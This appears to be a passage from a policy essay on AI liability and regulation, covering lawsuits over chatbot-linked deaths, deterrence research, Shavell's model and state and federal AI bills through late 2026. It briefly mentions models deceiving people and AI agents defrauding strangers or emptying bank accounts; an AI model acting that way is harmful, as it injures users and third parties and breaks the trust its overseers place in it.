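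Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight share the same lawyers, and that many of their accusations resemble claims that states had brought against Meta, which settled in August.

No jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of these cases by early December 2026. The suits against Character.AI that settled in January never went to trial. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible. Any effect of liability on chatbots so far must therefore have come from settlements, legal fees or the fear of a verdict.

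### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed, and when

Both companies have added protections since the suits began, most visibly for children. The table lists the main changes alongside the pressures from the same month.

| Date | Outside pressure | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces stricter limits on content for under-18s and a reminder after an hour's use |
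| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children, and the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI introduces reminders to take a break. After the Raines sue, it promises parental controls |
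| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose barring minors from them | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended conversations for under-18s |
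| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Character.AI settles with five families | OpenAI begins to introduce age estimation |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits hastened some of these changes. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Adam had died more than four months earlier, so the suit and its publicity are the obvious reasons for the timing. OpenAI also began work on age checks, one of the measures the family had asked the court to order, before any judgment. This is consistent with Senator Hawley's point that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself.

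But the order of events does not show whether the suits or other pressures led to these changes. Character.AI announced its ban one day after the senators proposed theirs, and five months after the judge let *Garcia* proceed. OpenAI introduced its break reminders about three weeks before the Raines sued, when newspapers were already reporting on troubled users. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it explained that few people still chose the model.

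Meta is a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Hawley opened an inquiry. Within about two weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. No family had sued Meta over a suicide linked to its chatbots, so press coverage and political pressure can produce similar changes without such a suit. But Meta was facing thousands of other suits over teenagers' use of its social networks and had seen what happened to Character.AI.

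The lawsuits also created some of the political pressure. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate because their children's cases were known across the country, and Garcia campaigned for California's law. Goldberg and Zipursky describe this interaction between lawsuits and politics. Even if the law led to Character.AI's ban, the lawsuits may have contributed indirectly.

The focus on children suggests that legislators may have influenced the changes. Hearings and bills were overwhelmingly about minors, and so were parental controls, age estimation and the ban. Many of the people suing OpenAI are adults or the families of adults, and the company can owe as much in damages for an adult's death as for a teenager's. If expected damages were the main motive, the most visible changes would probably have covered adults as well.

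There is no public data on whether any of these measures has prevented deaths. OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. A teenager whom Character.AI turns away may find another chatbot with fewer protections.

### Which findings carry over to general-purpose AI

Malpractice law probably gives doctors weaker incentives than large AI companies face. A surgeon's insurer pays for her mistakes and charges her much the same premium afterwards. Small deployers with ordinary insurance are closer to her position, but a large developer pays many of its own losses. For large companies, a better guide may be workers' compensation, which makes American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, because insurers raise a big employer's premium after accidents. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths would have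 been a fifth to a third higher without it.

Frakes and Jena's result on standards is perhaps the most useful for AI. Doctors seem to have responded when the law required them to follow a national standard that already existed. No comparable standard exists for testing a chatbot's advice or supervising an agent, so a large award may frighten a deployer that still doesn't know what to do. The executives interviewed in 1983 complained of the same problem.

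The road studies are about individual drivers, who risk their own lives by driving carelessly, whatever the liability rules are. A software company has no such personal reason to be careful, and it can calculate expected damages better than a motorist can, so liability might affect it more. But unlike a motorist, who knows how to drive more safely, a developer may not know how to stop its model from deceiving people.

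The aircraft findings apply only in part to AI. Higher prices kept old designs in the air because a small plane can fly for 50 years. OpenAI doesn't have this problem, since it can replace the model behind ChatGPT for every user in a day. But if liability makes commercial chatbots expensive or unhelpful, some people will download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, much as some pilots turned to home-built planes. Viscusi writes in the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* that courts may treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, which could keep a product off the market even if it is safer than what people use now. An example would be a chatbot that gives better medical advice than a web search but makes less familiar mistakes.

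The pilots in Helland and Tabarrok's study could protect themselves by flying less at night. A lawyer who uses AI for research can check every case it cites, and might check more carefully if she could not sue. A suicidal teenager is much less able to protect himself, and a stranger whose bank account an AI agent empties cannot do so at all. Removing liability would therefore lead these victims to take little of the extra caution that made flying safer after 1994.

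None of these studies covers a catastrophe, and none tests whether companies took as much care as they would if they had to pay for all the harm they caused. Zabinski and Black's 10% to 15% and Cohen and Dehejia's 6% measure how much harm increased when legislatures weakened liability. Even if both figures are right, hospitals and drivers could have been taking far too little care both before and after the change.

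## What AI statutes add and what they cost

A legislature that thinks deployers take too little care can make them easier to sue or write rules that apply whether or not anyone sues, and AI statutes do both. How much such a statute adds depends on which weakness of liability it fixes and how much general law already does. The most important general law here gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

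### Tests before anyone is hurt

In the running example, a deployer with $20 million skips a $1 million test because the test is worth only $0.6 million to it. A rule requiring the test could change this with a small fine. If inspectors caught half of the companies that skipped it, a fine just above $0.8 million would be enough, and the deployer could afford it.

General law seldom requires companies to test AI systems before deploying them. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software, but no statute requires a company to seek approval for a general-purpose chatbot. The FTC can act against unfair practices, which are those that cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot shoplifters without testing its accuracy. The settlement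 barred Rite Aid from using the technology for this purpose for five years. The FTC acted without an AI statute, but only after store staff had followed and searched innocent customers.

A testing rule also needs an agency that can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule would therefore constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time. The institute wants liability for severe harms to back up the rule, with no general exemption for companies that comply.

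### Disclosure

Companies may avoid studying a danger because the findings would help plaintiffs. In the earlier example, a developer expected to pay $10 million in damages if it stayed ignorant and $12 million if it investigated. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused. In the example, a surcharge of more than 20% would make investigating cheaper than staying ignorant, if the investigation itself cost nothing. He suggests similar penalties for developers that employ no independent auditors, and personal liability for their directors and officers after a catastrophe. But he doubts that these measures would be enough, because they all depend on a victim who sues and wins.

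A reporting duty can apply even when there is no victim. Schwarcz and Wolff think the United States made a mistake by leaving insurers to collect data on cyberattacks. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks until 2022, and they think reporting could have begun twenty years earlier. They admit that regulators will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which AI safeguards to require, but regulators could at least learn from reports what goes wrong and which safeguards help.

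General law can already force some disclosure. The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, in an inquiry begun that summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to the Axios article *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

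The FTC can examine safety records long before a private plaintiff could. But it normally keeps the documents confidential, and it chooses whom to investigate, whereas a reporting law gives every covered company the same duty. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company disobeys. Its powers are better suited to a chatbot that misleads its users than to a model that helps criminals attack a stranger.

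### Stopping a release

The prospect of damages will not stop a company that underestimates a danger or could never pay for the harm. A court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but whoever asks for the order must usually show that serious harm is likely. That would be very hard to show for a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, whether a private plaintiff or the FTC brought the case.

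An AI statute could give an official the power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would do this through emergency orders, according to a July 2026 summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Breaking the order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

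Officials can also block products that they should have allowed. Blocking the AI agent in the earlier example would avert about $1 billion of expected harm. If the chance of catastrophe were really one in 10 million, blocking the agent would avert only $11 million. It would then do more harm than good unless the agent's benefits were smaller than that.

### Standards and damages for courts to use

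Juries in negligence cases have no agreed standard for testing a chatbot. A statute could supply one, because in most states breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or as strong evidence of it, if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. Courts can also set standards, but only after an accident. In 1932, a federal appeals court held that two tugs that lost their barges in a storm should have carried working radios, although few owners then supplied them. Owners could learn little from that decision about what other equipment their tugs needed.

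Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should owe penalties or extra damages if it causes a catastrophe that it could plausibly have prevented with a precaution already in use at a comparable developer. This rule would keep up with industry practice, but a company might hesitate to adopt a new precaution that its rivals would then have to copy, or that it might later want to drop.

Statutes can also set minimum damages for losses too small to sue over. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation if the actual loss is smaller. General consumer laws sometimes set lower minimums. New York's, for example, lets victims of deceptive practices claim at least $50. That would exceed the $20 loss from bad tax advice, but the taxpayer would have to show that the company had deceived her, not just that the advice was wrong. No general law requires most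 deployers to carry insurance.

### Shavell's model of using both

Shavell's model explains how a legal minimum and liability can work together. The regulator must set one standard of care for everyone, because it knows how dangerous companies are on average but not how dangerous each one is. Each company knows how dangerous it is but may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages.

In his numerical example, a party that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability e^(−x/10). The harm an accident would cause varies by party and is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000. A regulator acting alone would require everyone to spend $86.12, the best amount for a party that could cause the average harm of $55,000. The least dangerous parties would spend about $17 too much, and the most dangerous about $6 too little.

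The best combination depends on how well liability works.

| What each party owns | Chance of being sued | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum alongside liability | Who spends more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Parties that could cause over about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Parties that could cause over about $31,000 of harm |
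| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Nobody |

When liability works fairly well, the regulator can lower the minimum that parties must spend on precautions. The more dangerous parties still spend above it because they fear being sued, and the less dangerous ones no longer waste money on precautions they don't need. When liability is weak, nobody spends more than the minimum, so the regulator has to set it as high as it would if there were no lawsuits.

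Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies do not. With the assets and chance of suit in the table's top row, the best minimum is $81 if companies underestimate the harm by $10,000, and zero if they overestimate it by the same amount. AI developers usually know more than governments, but an intelligence agency may know better than any laboratory which terrorist groups are looking for help with a weapon.

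For AI, the model supports a modest legal minimum for rich companies that victims can easily identify and sue, and a stricter one for companies with few assets and for harms that are hard to trace. However, it assumes that the regulator chooses the minimum well and can enforce it without cost.

### What statutes cost

Weil expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax, because they understand frontier AI less well than the companies do. Negligence has the same problem, since a jury deciding what care was reasonable knows even less than an agency. Strict liability avoids the problem, which is one reason Weil prefers it. He also argues that a company facing full liability would adopt the clearly worthwhile precautions even without a rule requiring them, but this argument fails for a company that could not pay the damages.

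Statutes can also become outdated as the technology changes. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to produce equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, the law may not cover them. The law requires a state department to recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Liability doesn't depend on a computing threshold, although courts take years to work out how old doctrines apply to new products.

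Compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. If audits and reports cost $2 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends a fifth of it on them, while a leading developer spends a far smaller share. Legislators therefore often exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July varied its requirements by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These exemptions help competition, but they excuse the companies least able to pay damages, and Shavell's model implies that those companies most need a rule.

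Companies also try to shape the rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. An agency that depends on a few companies for information and for its staff's future jobs may come to adopt their views. Juries are harder to influence because they sit for a single case, but companies can also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits.

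Regulators can be too harsh as well as too friendly to industry. Weil thinks safety rules strengthened in 1974 almost entirely stifled American nuclear power, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. Construction costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back, but his example is a fair warning that regulators may ignore the benefits of a product they block.

#### Compliance as a shield

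A safety rule can also weaken liability. A company that obeys a regulation can usually still be found negligent, but legislatures can change this, and courts sometimes read a statute as having done so. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks most state suits claiming that the device was unsafe. A year later it held that federal approval of a drug's label does not block suits over inadequate warnings.

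If meeting the legal minimum shields a party from lawsuits, liability gives it no reason to take more care than that. In the top row of Shavell's example, the most dangerous party spends about $89 on care when the law requires $70. With a shield, it would spend only $70, and its accidents would be more than six times as likely. A shield does less harm if the legal standard is as high as it should be, but nobody yet knows what that standard would be for general-purpose AI.

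### Who would rely on liability, and how far

The Trump administration comes close to claiming that existing liability is enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But the administration has also gone beyond private lawsuits by instructing developers directly. On October 9, 2026, its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It has since given them until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

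Weil would make liability the main policy because it charges companies for the risks they create without telling them how to reduce those risks. His version of liability needs legislation, and he also supports direct rules where lawsuits cannot work. He would consider regulating the release of open models, which can speed up an AI race without making anyone liable. He also thinks companies may need government help, and some rules, to protect their models from hackers working for foreign states.

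Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would instead use tort law to fill gaps until a proper system of regulation exists. They worry about slow courts and reckless companies, problems Weil would address with early legislation and compulsory insurance. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of statute to write.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability to do little to discipline insured companies, except in the case of visible, frequent accidents such as self-driving car crashes. Their scepticism applies less to large developers that pay most of their own losses.

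Dean Ball worries more about overregulation. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), would require transparency about frontier systems and "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of governing AI. It would also create a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules. His other proposals would replace some tort suits with private certification and negotiated contracts. Across these proposals, he trusts private agreements more than courts, and courts more than regulators.

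#### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because people understood AI safety poorly and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He quotes this passage in his 2026 article and withdraws it, writing that understanding is still poor but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". He cites an Anthropic model that, according to the company, had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

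His other reasons are that liability discourages developers from studying risks and that a company facing ruin may gamble. Neither depends on new capabilities. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to let independent firms or officials check that they do.

His position has changed less than the headline of his 2024 article suggests, because in the same year he and his co-authors said they would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. He also still defends negligence as the best basis for private suits. The biggest change is that in 2026 he treats ignorance as a reason to require research, whereas in 2024 he treated it as a reason to delay detailed rules. The two positions are compatible, since a legislature can order a company to study a danger without knowing how to fix it.

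### The law in December 2026

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which the legislature reduced from $10 million in an earlier draft. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this limit holds even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that could save $5 million by ignoring its own framework would gain financially even after paying one maximum fine.

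However, the limit on fines for breaking SB 53 does not cap damages in tort. The law gives people injured by a model no new right to sue, but a plaintiff could use a developer's violation of its own safety framework as evidence of carelessness. A developer can reduce this exposure by promising less in its framework. Ramakrishnan also notes that the legislature's findings refer to developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which a plaintiff could cite to argue that a duty exists.

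New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires similar safety frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it leaves enforcement to the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill by June 2026.

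Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Control over models | What it would do to liability |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
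| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, with independent evaluation | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government standards, with government evaluators inside companies | Makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would do most for victims, because it would apparently close the gap in negligence law that leaves strangers defrauded by an AI agent without a claim against the developer. It would do less for someone injured by a deployer's careless instructions. The sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal a "floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. This resembles Shavell's combination of a minimum with liability above it. But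 most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, and by then developers will have replaced today's models several times.

Other federal bills focus on lawsuits. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI systems. It would also cancel contract terms between developers and deployers that unreasonably limit liability, according to a section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hardware retailer in the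 earlier example might then recover more from its developer than the $60,000 it had paid in fees.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, but the companies still could not pay for the largest disasters. The institute's second model law would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model and let victims collect from developers, distributors and deployers together.

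### Immunity and federal pre-emption

Some proposals would weaken existing liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. If a developer carelessly skipped a test and its model then produced a faulty diagnosis, the doctor who relied on it could owe the patient damages, but the developer would owe nothing. The doctor could check individual diagnoses, but only the developer could correct the model for every hospital. In return for the protection, Lummis would require developers to be transparent, which would help doctors choose between products but would not compensate their patients.

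A federal framework described by The Fulcrum would go further and free developers from responsibility when a third party misuses their tools. This would protect developers from suits over crimes they could not have prevented, but it would also remove their financial reason to make misuse harder.

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state law, could have an even wider effect because tort law is mostly state law. How much state law survives depends on the exact wording. A House draft from June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Ordinary negligence law would probably have survived because it does not target AI, but a state statute imposing strict liability on frontier developers probably would not have. California's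 ban on blaming the AI itself would have been a harder case, since it covers users and deployers as well as developers.

Pre-emption can also come with new duties. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March, would also impose a duty of care on developers and deployers. It would override some state AI rules but let states give greater protection, and according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), one of its clauses may leave substantial room for general state consumer-protection law. A federal duty of care would help victims most in states whose courts had refused to recognise one.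 If it replaced state tort law without letting victims sue, only the agency responsible for the duty could enforce it against companies.

Pre-emption has lost support in Congress during 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks, but the revised bill would not. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set binding standards without overriding stronger state laws. Companies that operate nationally would still prefer one set of rules to fifty, and Congress could set uniform rules for testing and reporting while leaving injured people free to sue under state law.
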